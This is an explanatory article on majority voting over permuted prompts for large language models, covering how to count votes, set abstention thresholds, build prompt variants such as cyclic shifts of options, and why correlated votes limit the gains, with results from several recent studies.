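# Majority voting over permuted prompts, with abstention when the answers disagree

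## The procedure and the three numbers that judge it

Majority voting over permuted prompts is a way to get more reliable answers from a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written prompt. A developer asks the model the same question several times, changing the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. The system returns the most frequent answer unless its lead is too small. In that case the system abstains, and either leaves the question open or passes it to a person or a stronger model.

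The method is useful because language models can change their answers when only the layout changes. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 1,700 questions from graduate-level and law examinations, and reversed the order of the options. After the reversal, GPT-6.1-sol picked a different option on 170 questions. Its score barely moved because 56 right answers became wrong and 62 wrong ones became right, while the other 52 went from one wrong option to another. Voting is meant to make use of these changes, which a single test score doesn't show.

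### From one question to one answer

The procedure starts with n prompt variants, which are forms of a question that should all have the same answer. A permuted prompt is a variant that differs only in the order of its parts, such as the answer options or the worked examples before the question. The developer collects a reply to each variant in a separate request, so that no earlier reply can influence a later one.

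Nobody can count these replies until they share one labelling. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and there are five variants:

| Variant | A | B | C | D | Reply | City meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | A | Canberra |
| 2 | Perth | Melbourne | Sydney | Canberra | D | Canberra |
| 3 | Sydney | Perth | Canberra | Melbourne | A | Sydney |
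| 4 | Melbourne | Canberra | Perth | Sydney | B | Canberra |
| 5 | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | D | Canberra |

Counting letters gives a tie between A and D, while counting cities gives Canberra four votes and Sydney one. The Sydney vote in variant 3 might come from position bias, a tendency to choose an option for its place or letter rather than its content. Song and colleagues avoid part of the problem with counting letters by keeping each option's identifier with its text, but they also map every reply back to the original list before counting.

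After the count, the rest is short. The plurality answer is the most frequent one, whether or not it has more than half of the votes; an answer with more than half has a strict majority. The vote share is the fraction of variants that give the plurality answer, here 4/5 or 0.8. The threshold is the smallest vote share at which the system answers. Below it, the system abstains. If a₁, …, aₙ are the answers after mapping:

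- plurality answer = the answer a that occurs most often among a₁, …, aₙ
- vote share = (number of variants that give the plurality answer) / n
- decision = answer if vote share ≥ threshold, otherwise abstain

With few variants, the threshold is easier to state in votes ("four of five") than as a fraction (0.8). A low threshold can have no effect. With five votes over four options, some option always gets at least two, so a threshold of two votes never makes the system abstain.

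The procedure needs a rule for ties, such as a 2–2–1 split. Song and colleagues score a tie as if the system picked one of the leading answers at random. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, count it as "no consensus", which amounts to abstaining. The second rule seems more natural when the system can already abstain. The choice matters only at low thresholds, because a tied answer never has more than half of the votes.

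Votes can also be counted over repeated answers to an identical prompt, which is called resampling. These answers can differ because most models choose their words partly at random, so resampling exposes a different kind of disagreement from reordering the options. Song and colleagues compared eight identical requests with eight orders of the options. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer all eight times on 82.0% of questions when the order stayed fixed and on 80.9% when it changed, so reordering added little to the disagreement that repetition produced. For the two tested versions of Jev, a proprietary model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives, the figure fell from about 84% to between 57.7% and 59.1%. A threshold that suits Jev's resampled answers would therefore be applied to quite different vote shares on permuted prompts. Much of the published evidence on thresholds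 comes from resampling or from polling several models, and it may not apply to permuted prompts.

### Coverage, answered accuracy and overall accuracy

Take a test of N questions. The system answers A of them, and C of those answers are correct.

- coverage = A / N
- answered accuracy = C / A
- overall accuracy = C / N = coverage × answered accuracy

Overall accuracy counts an abstention as not correct. Answered accuracy leaves abstentions out, which makes it easy to inflate. A system that answers only one easy question in a hundred, and gets it right, scores 100%. When Song and colleagues kept only the questions on which all eight orders produced the same answer, GLM-5.3-Flash had an answered accuracy of 82.2% and GPT-6.1-sol 78.5%. But GLM-5.3-Flash was unanimous on 35.0% of the questions and GPT-6.1-sol on 80.9%, so under this rule GLM-5.3-Flash answers about 29% of all questions correctly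 and GPT-6.1-sol about 64%. Answered accuracy alone can't show which model is better, because that depends on how harmful an abstention is.

The baseline for these three numbers is single-prompt accuracy, the average accuracy of one variant used alone, with no vote and no abstention. Comparing the vote with one order that happened to do badly would make voting look more effective than it is, so Song and colleagues take the mean over all eight orders.

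Other papers use different names for these measures. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call coverage "yield" and answered accuracy "trust", and use "accuracy" for overall accuracy. Readers who take their "accuracy" to mean the accuracy of the answers given will misread the paper's curves. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) also call coverage "participation" in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Statisticians tend to report errors instead of successes. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) do so in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, where they report "selective risk", the average loss over the answered questions. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, selective risk is 1 minus answered accuracy. Answered accuracy is also called "retained accuracy", which is different from "retention" in the work of Song and colleagues,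 the fraction of initially correct answers that stay correct under every later order.

### An invented example with 100 questions

In this invented example, a model answers 100 four-option questions, each in five variants. On 50 questions, all five answers agree, and the shared answer is correct on 46. On 18 questions, the top answer gets four votes and is correct on 13. On 16 questions, it gets three votes and is correct on 9. On the last 16, the top answer gets two votes and the other three options get one each, and the top answer is correct on 6.

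Single-prompt accuracy here is 68%, or 340 correct out of 500 individual answers. The questions on which the plurality answer is right contribute 46×5 + 13×4 + 9×3 + 6×2 = 321 correct answers. The other 26 questions contribute the remaining 19. Ten of the 26 have a 2–1–1–1 split, in which every option has a vote, so the correct option has exactly one. We assume the other nine correct votes come from the questions with three or four votes for a wrong answer.

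| Threshold (votes of 5) | Answered | Correct | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 74 | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 84 | 68 | 84% | 81% | 68% |
| 4 | 68 | 59 | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| 5 | 50 | 46 | 50% | 92% | 46% |

In the first row the system never abstains, so the rise from 68% to 74% comes entirely from voting. Every later row loses some correct answers in order to remove wrong ones, and at a threshold of three votes overall accuracy is already back to that of a single prompt. The trade-off also worsens as the threshold rises. Going from two votes to three removes ten wrong answers and six right ones, while going from four to five removes five wrong answers and thirteen right ones. Four wrong answers remain even at five votes. These are consistent errors, which no threshold can remove because all five variants agree on them.

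A real experiment shows the same pattern as this simplified example. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a vote among four different models, each answering directly, on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench. When every question was answered, 73.4% of the answers were correct. Requiring at least three of the four models to agree gave 71.8% coverage and 88.8% answered accuracy. Requiring all four to agree gave 53.4% coverage and 92.5% answered accuracy. The experiment varied the models rather than the prompt, so it is not evidence about permuted prompts in particular.

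### Vote share and pairwise agreement

Some studies measure consistency by a different quantity, the probability that two variants picked at random give the same answer. It is easy to mistake for the vote share and it is usually lower. Suppose only two answers compete, with shares v and 1 − v. Two independent picks then agree with probability

v² + (1 − v)²

Setting this equal to 0.8 and solving gives v = (1 + √0.6)/2, so a pairwise agreement of 0.8 corresponds to a vote share of about 0.89. A vote share of 0.8 corresponds to a pairwise agreement of only 0.68. Anyone who reads "80% consistency" in a paper and sets the threshold at four votes of five has therefore chosen a looser rule than the paper's figure suggests.

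The gap between vote share and pairwise agreement is wider when there are few variants, because a variant cannot be paired with itself. A 4–1 split among five variants has a vote share of 0.8, but only six of its ten pairs agree. When there are more than two different answers, the vote share no longer determines pairwise agreement. For example, 3–2 and 3–1–1 splits both have a vote share of 0.6, but four pairs agree in the first and three in the second. The procedure always applies its threshold to the vote share.

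### Where the parts came from

Abstention is much older than language models. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. One of Chow's criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the general relation between errors and rejections under the best possible rule, which rejects a character when even its most probable reading has a probability below some cut-off. No other rule rejects fewer characters for a given error rate. But Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. Prompt voting uses the vote share in place of the probability of being right, and the vote share is not guaranteed to be a good substitute.

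El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for this reject option and described the system as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to release the prediction. The current definitions of coverage and selective risk follow from that pair. El-Yaniv and Wiener also analysed a unanimity rule, which assumes that some classifier in a known set is correct on every case. The rule keeps all the classifiers in the set that fit the training data and gives an answer only where they all agree. Such an answer cannot be wrong, because the correct classifier is one of those that agree. Voting over prompt variants looks similar but lacks this guarantee, because all the votes come from one model, and that model may get the question wrong under every variant.

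Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a threshold on a confidence score to decide when a neural network should answer. They required only that the score rank safer cases higher, not that it be a true probability. Varying the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, and the table above gives four points on it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes one common target on such a curve, the greatest coverage that keeps selective risk under a set limit.

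Voting began with mathematics problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning 40 times for the same prompt, with random decoding, and took the most frequent final answer. They called this a majority vote, though the formula picks the plurality answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with a single deterministic answer to 74.4%. The share of samples that agreed with the winning answer also correlated with accuracy, so they proposed using it to identify questions the model may be unable to answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge before answering whether it could solve a mathematics problem or should hand it over. The trained model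 scored 0.80 on macro F1, which weights both kinds of decision equally. Self-consistency over five resampled answers did nearly as well without training, scoring 0.78.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues turn that signal into an adjustable rule by letting the required number of votes range from one, which is plain plurality voting, to all n. Their votes again come from resampled answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested voting over permuted prompts in their 2022 work, as an alternative to self-consistency. They shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times, generated one deterministic answer from each order, and took a majority vote. On GSM8K, this raised LaMDA-137B's accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 answers sampled from an unshuffled prompt. The order of the examples was the only source of variety in the permuted vote, and it produced little useful variety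 on these problems.

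## Making the prompt variants

A good variant leaves the right answer alone but gives the model some chance of replying differently. Developers can make one in several ways:

| What changes | Example | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Canberra moves from A to D | The model depends on an option's place or letter |
| Option labels | 1–4 replace A–D | The model depends on the symbol |
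| Order of worked examples | The last example moves to the front | The model gives some examples more weight because of their place |
| Wording of the question | "What is Australia's capital?" becomes "Which city is the capital of Australia?" | The model depends on the phrasing |
| Template | The prompt asks for a letter only, or for reasoning first | The model depends on the instructions or the reply format |

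Moving an option normally changes both its position and its letter. If the answer changes, we can't tell whether the model favored the first position or the letter A. Swapping the labels without moving the options separates the two effects. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues traced much of the bias to the label symbols and found a further effect of position that varied with the model and the task.

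Templates need more care, because a new template can change the model's accuracy. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of examination questions in 57 subjects, from 81.8% to 89.1% by asking it to reason before answering. A vote that mixes the two templates gives answers from the weaker one the same weight as answers from the stronger one. The difference is much smaller for models that always reason first. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three templates, and GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three. Small trials can easily make one template look better than another. One small model's scores ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% across templates on a separate test of 77 questions, but only from 61.7% to 63.2% on the larger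 set.

Resampling can only expose randomness in how the model produces its answer. At temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable next word, there should be none, though commercial services don't guarantee this. Hanna and Feng asked 100 MMLU questions four times each at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer every time on all 100, Qwen2.5-7B on 99, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 and Llama-3.1-8B on 90. A vote over resampled answers would therefore have shown little disagreement. But putting the options in four different orders changed the answer on 20% to 55% of the full set of 1,140 questions, depending on the model.

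### When variants are not equivalent

A paraphrase can change a question's meaning in ways that are easy to miss. For example, "Which of these medicines is safe in pregnancy?" may have no right answer among the options, but changing "safe" to "safest" ensures that it has one. If one variant in five changes the meaning like this, the system loses a vote and may abstain unnecessarily. It is worse if most of the variants change the meaning in the same way, because the system then gives a confident answer to the wrong question. Someone has to check that the original answer still holds for each paraphrase, which is probably the most laborious part of using them.

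Reordering the options usually needs no such check, but "all of the above" is an exception. If it is the fourth option and the right answer, the other three cyclic shifts move it above one or more of the options it refers to, which changes its meaning. Hanna and Feng counted 78 questions with an option of this type among their 1,140 from MMLU. It was the right answer to 41 of them, and in 37 of those it was in slot D. When studies rotate such questions, some of the changed answers may therefore be sensible because the question's meaning has changed.

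A developer can rewrite "all of the above" as "all of the other options", or keep it last and rotate only the rest, but then its position never varies. An option such as "both A and C" needs its letters updated for each new order. Showing the options one at a time doesn't help. When Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, it got 53.8% of the 78 questions right, compared with 75.6% when it saw the options together.

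### Position bias and cyclic shifts

A simple model of position bias gives each option a score made of two parts:

score of option j in slot r = cⱼ + bᵣ

Here cⱼ is the model's score for the option's content and bᵣ is its score for the slot. The model picks the option with the highest total. If one option's content score is far above the others, the model picks that option in any order. If the top two content scores are close, it picks whichever of the two is in the higher-scoring slot.

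Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed this kind of interaction in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), conjecturing that order matters when a model is unsure between its leading choices and also has a positional preference. Later measurements support the part about uncertainty. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. In a random pair of one question whose answer changed between orders and one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller gap between its two most probable options about 85% of the time. This is a correlation, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty causes the changes.

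Cyclic shifts are a cheap way to cancel the slot preference. With n options, the developer makes n orders by repeatedly moving the first option to the end. Every option then occupies every slot exactly once. Adding up the scores of option j over all n orders gives

n·cⱼ + (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

The part in brackets is the same for every option, so the average score ranks the options by content alone. This assumes the slot preference stays constant across orders, which is only roughly true of real models.

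Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The question asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. At full precision the model chose the flashlights in every order. They then simulated a compressed copy, which stores each of the model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, and this copy answered A every time:

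| Shift | A | B | C | D | Reply | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flashlights and extra batteries | hats and sunscreen | raincoats and umbrellas | insect spray and jackets | A | flashlights |
| 2 | hats and sunscreen | raincoats and umbrellas | insect spray and jackets | flashlights and extra batteries | A | hats |
| 3 | raincoats and umbrellas | insect spray and jackets | flashlights and extra batteries | hats and sunscreen | A | raincoats |
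| 4 | insect spray and jackets | flashlights and extra batteries | hats and sunscreen | raincoats and umbrellas | A | insect spray |

The average probability over the four orders was 0.38 for the flashlights and 0.24 for the next option, so averaging recovers the right answer. (They picked the question by a rule that looks for this pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.)

Each option gets one vote, so the slot preference cancels, but the vote also discards the weaker preference for the flashlights that remained in the probabilities. The vote share is 0.25, so any threshold of two or more votes makes the system abstain, which is reasonable when the replies carry no information about content.

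Most cases are less extreme. Suppose a model replies either with the option it favours for its content or with whatever is in slot A. In one of the four cyclic shifts, the favoured option is in slot A, so it always gets that vote. If the model follows content in k of the other three shifts, the favoured option gets 1 + k votes, and the remaining votes go to different options, one each. The favoured option therefore wins the plurality with a vote share of 0.5 when k = 1, and its share rises to 0.75 when k = 2. So cyclic shifts protect the vote against quite a strong slot preference, but they don't help if the option the model favours for its content is wrong.

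### Random orders and all possible orders

Random orders balance the slots only on average. If a developer draws four orders of four options independently, slot A holds four different options only 4!/4⁴ of the time, or about 9%. The same option lands in slot A at least three times with probability 52/256, or about 20%. A model that always replies A would then give that option three or four votes, and a system with a threshold of three votes would answer based only on position. The four cyclic shifts prevent this because they put each option in slot A exactly once. With random draws, the risk shrinks as the number of orders grows.

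Using all n! orders also balances the slots, but it takes 24 requests for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. Using the original order and its reversal takes only two requests but only partly balances the slots. With four options, reversal swaps slot A with D and B with C, so it cancels a steady decline in preference from A to D but not a preference for the two outer slots over the inner ones. Ok and colleagues estimate that, on four-option questions, about half of a typical model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remains after the reversal.

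Running all 24 orders exposes more instability than running four. On the eight open-weight models that Ok and colleagues ran under all 24 orders, the answer changed at least once on 37.7% of questions under the four cyclic shifts, on 35.7% under four random orders and on 47.2% under all 24. About one in ten questions that were stable under the cyclic shifts changed answer within another balanced set of four orders, so a unanimous vote under cyclic shifts can overstate how stable an answer is. One likely reason is that a cyclic shift keeps nearly every option next to the same neighbours, so it can't reveal whether the neighbours affect the answer.

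*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compared exactly balanced orders with random orders and a single fixed order. Six open-weight models graded texts by choosing a score from a list, and the orders applied to the scores in that list. Each grade was the mean of ten readings. Grades from balanced and random orders agreed with human graders about equally well, with no clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Balanced orders clearly beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12, mostly for models with a strong bias. Where reordering helped, about two thirds of the gain came with the first three orders and about 85% with the first five. However, the study tested grades on a scale rather than questions with one right answer, and an unlucky draw of random orders affects a mean of ten readings less than a vote among four. With few variants, cyclic shifts still seem the safer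 choice, since they need no more model calls than random orders.

### Two very small models

Khan and colleagues measured how much the order of the answer options matters on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and are tiny by current standards. Each model answered 1,200 four-option questions, 300 from each of four benchmarks on science, general knowledge and everyday situations. Every question appeared with its options in eight orders, the four cyclic shifts of the original order and the four cyclic shifts of its reversal. The researchers read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly, without sampling or reasoning, so none of the changes in the answers come from random decoding.

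| At full precision | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changed within the eight orders | 77% | 55% |
| Disagreement between one original shift and one reversed shift | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| Accuracy with one order | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy after averaging four shifts | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Disagreement between the two four-shift averages | 19.3% | 15.3% |

The gains are 5.3 and 3.8 points before rounding. They come from averaging probabilities, an alternative to voting, though the two methods had similar accuracy in the compressed models. The last row shows the remaining order sensitivity. The two averages pick different options on between a seventh and a fifth of the questions, even though both are perfectly balanced over the slots. A constant slot preference can't explain this, because the balancing cancels it out.

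Compression also changed which slot the smaller model favored. It put 40% of its answers in slot D at full precision and 78% in slot A at 4 bits. Developers should therefore measure position bias on the version of the model that will answer the questions.

Agreement between orders also helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had more of the four orders behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The figure was 70% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger, against 69% and 78% for the model's own confidence under a single order. At full precision, then, running four orders instead of one improved the ranking very little. At 4 bits, the smaller model's confidence fell close to chance, at 56%, while agreement still reached 65%. They did not test a threshold, so these figures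 show only that the vote share ranks answers better than chance.

### Voting against removing the order

Hanna and Feng ran a similar test on four larger models through commercial services. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, all at temperature 0. One method was a plurality vote over the cyclic shifts. Others tried to keep the order away from the model. In two-stage prompting, the model answers without seeing the options, and a second request matches that answer to one of them. In isolated scoring, the model sees one option at a time and rates it from 0 to 100. The MMLU results were:

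| Model | Answer changed within four shifts | Accuracy, original order | Cyclic vote | Two-stage | Isolated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 81.8% | 82.1% | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 84.5% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 68.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 61.9% | 59.4% | 55.9% |

The vote scored higher than the original order for every model, and did so again on ARC-Challenge, where only 6% to 30% of answers changed. Most of the gains were small, though, and after correction for multiple comparisons only one of the eight was statistically significant, the rise from 77.2% to 80.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge. The baseline also uses only the original order instead of averaging over all four, so it is not quite the single-prompt accuracy defined earlier.

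Part of Claude Haiku 4.5's gain may come from getting more usable replies rather than from changing the order. In the original order, its replies to 35 MMLU questions were unreadable and counted as wrong. With four replies per question, only 13 questions had no usable answer. Among answered questions, accuracy was slightly lower with the vote (86.4%) than without it (87.2%).

The alternatives were less reliable. Isolated scoring can't depend on the order of the options, but it raised accuracy in only three of the eight cases and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy by almost seven points. Two-stage prompting cut GPT-4.1 mini's share of changed answers from 20.3% to 12.6% with no clear change in accuracy. In the most extreme version of two-stage prompting, a program instead of a model matched the free answer to an option by comparing the texts. No answer changed with the order, but GPT-4.1 mini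 got only 46.7% of the MMLU questions right. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so a high vote share means little until someone has checked it against correct answers.

Reasoning made the vote more useful for three of the four models. When each reply included a short chain of reasoning, the cyclic vote beat a single reasoned answer on MMLU by 3.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 0.2 points lower. But reasoned answers also varied more when the prompt stayed the same. Over four identical requests, Llama-3.1-8B repeated its answer on only 73 of 100 questions. Some of the extra gain may come from asking several times rather than from permuting the prompt, and the experiment didn't include a vote over identical prompts to separate these effects.

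### The newest models

Ok and colleagues did make such a comparison for three recent OpenAI models, though for disagreement and not for accuracy. Each answered MMLU questions with a single letter, under the four cyclic shifts and once more under the original order. The table gives the share of questions on which two replies differed:

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
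| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6-luna changed its answer detectably more often when the order changed than when the same request was repeated. Its answer changed in at least one of the four shifts on 34.2% of questions, which would have looked like much stronger evidence of order sensitivity without the repeated request for comparison. The result for GPT-6.1-sol matches what Song and colleagues found on much harder questions. For models like these, permuted prompts seem to offer little variety that resampling would not.

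Slightly older reasoning models were also stable on questions that they found easy. When Ku shuffled the options of the 1,037 law school questions once, GPT-5 switched between right and wrong answers on 5 of them. The share of questions with such a switch ranged from 0.5% to 6.2% across the six large models, and was 25% and 30% for two small ones. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Ku attributes the small models' changes to randomness because gains and losses were about equal. That argument is weak, since a model that favoured certain positions would also show roughly equal gains and losses. A random shuffle moves the right answer into a favoured position about as often as out of it. Better evidence for randomness is that no model chose some letters significantly more often than others.

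Position bias still exists, though. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five courses of action in crisis scenarios, with the order randomised every time. In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased model. The effect is small, but with that many answers it is far too large to be due to chance.

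The effect of option order can be much larger when a model has little else to go on. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last of the four options 45% of the time and the first only 7.7%. It picked the right answer 12.2% of the time when that answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. A low rate of changed answers on an easy benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often answers will change on questions the model can barely answer, where abstention matters most.

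## When the most frequent answer beats a single prompt

When the system never abstains, voting is worth the extra model calls only if the most frequent answer is right more often than the answer to a single prompt. The oldest result on this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and independently picks the right one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, its accuracy falls towards zero instead.

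Suppose two voters join a jury with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the current majority leads by one vote and they both vote against it. If each voter is right with probability p, changes from wrong to right and changes from right to wrong occur in the ratio p to 1 − p, so the extra voters help when p is above one half and hurt when it is below.

The first two columns of percentages below follow from the theorem. The last column is for questions with four possible answers instead of two, with ties broken at random.

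| Votes | Two answers, right one 70% likely | Two answers, right one 40% likely | Four answers, right one 40% likely, wrong ones 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 51% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% | 69% |

These figures average close and clear votes together. As *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out, 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right decision 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% when they split 8–6. This is the basic reason abstaining on close votes can help.

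*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions behind the theorem: the voters are equally competent, they do better than chance, they are independent, each votes for exactly one option, and there are only two options. Voting over prompts often violates several of these, and the most important are independence and the limit of two options.

### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any other. As the number of independent replies grows, the most frequent answer converges on the one the model is most likely to give to that question. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and no wrong answer has more than 20%, voting over enough replies gets the question right almost every time.

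Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give a bound on how fast this happens. Let p₁ be the probability that one reply gives the right answer, p₂ to p_K the probabilities of the wrong answers, and N the number of independent replies. If p₁ is the largest of these probabilities, then

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σ e^(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²), summed over the wrong answers k = 2, …, K

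Each term in the sum is an upper limit on the chance that wrong answer k ties with or beats the right answer. The terms are added because any one of the wrong answers could keep the right answer from winning. The exponent contains the squared gap between the square roots of the two probabilities, so halving that gap quadruples the number of replies needed to keep the term the same size. Wrong answers that the model rarely gives add almost nothing to the sum.

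The bound is quite loose. In the four-answer example, it guarantees nothing below 33 votes and reaches 90% only at 100 votes, although the true accuracy is already 69% at 15 votes. The bound is more useful for showing what the result depends on than for choosing the number of prompts.

If some wrong answer k is more likely than the right one, the bound points the other way:

P(the vote is right) ≤ e^(−N(√p_k − √p₁)²)

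More votes then make the system more certain to be wrong.

When the developer draws a random order for each prompt, the probabilities in these formulas are averages over the possible orders. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 40% of the time under every order, and that the order determines which of three wrong options it gives the other 60% of the time. If the developer resamples a single order, that wrong option has a probability of 60% and the right answer loses. If the order changes with each request and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one given, each has a probability of only 20% on average and the right answer wins. So permuting the prompt can improve the vote even though each individual reply is still right only 40% of the time.

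Right answers often win with less than half of the votes. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 resampled answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. About 27% of single answers were right. The right answer had more than half of the probability on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most frequent answer on 45%. Accuracy under voting levelled off near 45% by about 64 samples, even though at least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems.

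### Gains on some questions, losses on others

A large vote raises accuracy from p₁ to almost 100% on a question where the right answer is the most likely, but lowers it to almost zero on a question where a wrong answer is the most likely. The net gain is the sum of these changes over all questions. In the invented example with 100 questions, voting added 9.8 correct answers on the 74 questions where it picked the right option and lost 3.8 on the other 26, for a net gain of six points.

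Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this question by question for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Each model answered the identical prompt 64 times or slightly more, so this was resampling:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy with a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
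| Questions on which the vote did worse than one sample | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the gains can be larger than the losses. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, the right answer has a probability below 50%, so a large vote can lose at most 50 percentage points. Many losses are much smaller. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, for example, voting can lower its accuracy by only five points. When the right answer is the most likely one on a four-option question, its probability can be just above 25%, so voting can gain almost 75 points.

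Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first eight samples to decide which questions to vote on, but this did no better than voting on every question. The average gain therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a gain on one test may not carry over to a harder one.

### Why many votes can be worth only a few

Condorcet's voters make their mistakes independently. Replies from one model have the same training and the same question in common, so when one reply is wrong the others are more likely to be wrong too. A standard measure of this is ρ, the correlation between whether one vote is right and whether another is. It is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics to convert n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

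effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voters. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) notes.

In the mathematics data, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 across all problems, which limits the effective number to 2.5. This correlation came almost entirely from large differences in difficulty between problems. Across repeated runs on the same problem, the correlation was about 0.0007, so the samples for a given question behaved almost exactly like independent draws.

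This matters because Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right every time. A model that is right 70% of the time on average may be right 95% of the time on some questions and 10% on others. Voting improves the easy questions and ruins the hard ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers:

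P(the majority is right) ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / effective votes))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, accuracy levels off at about 75% as the number of votes grows, whereas it would approach 100% if the votes were independent.

Correlation doesn't always impose such a limit. *Odds Law* shows that the error rate of a majority vote with very many voters equals the probability that the shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. If they never do, the vote still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

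One of those shared circumstances is the order of the options. When a developer resamples one prompt, any bias from that order affects every vote. Shuffling the options for each request makes this bias vary between votes, but the model, the question, and most of what makes the question hard stay the same. Eight permuted prompts are therefore worth fewer than eight independent voters, though how many fewer depends on the model and the test.

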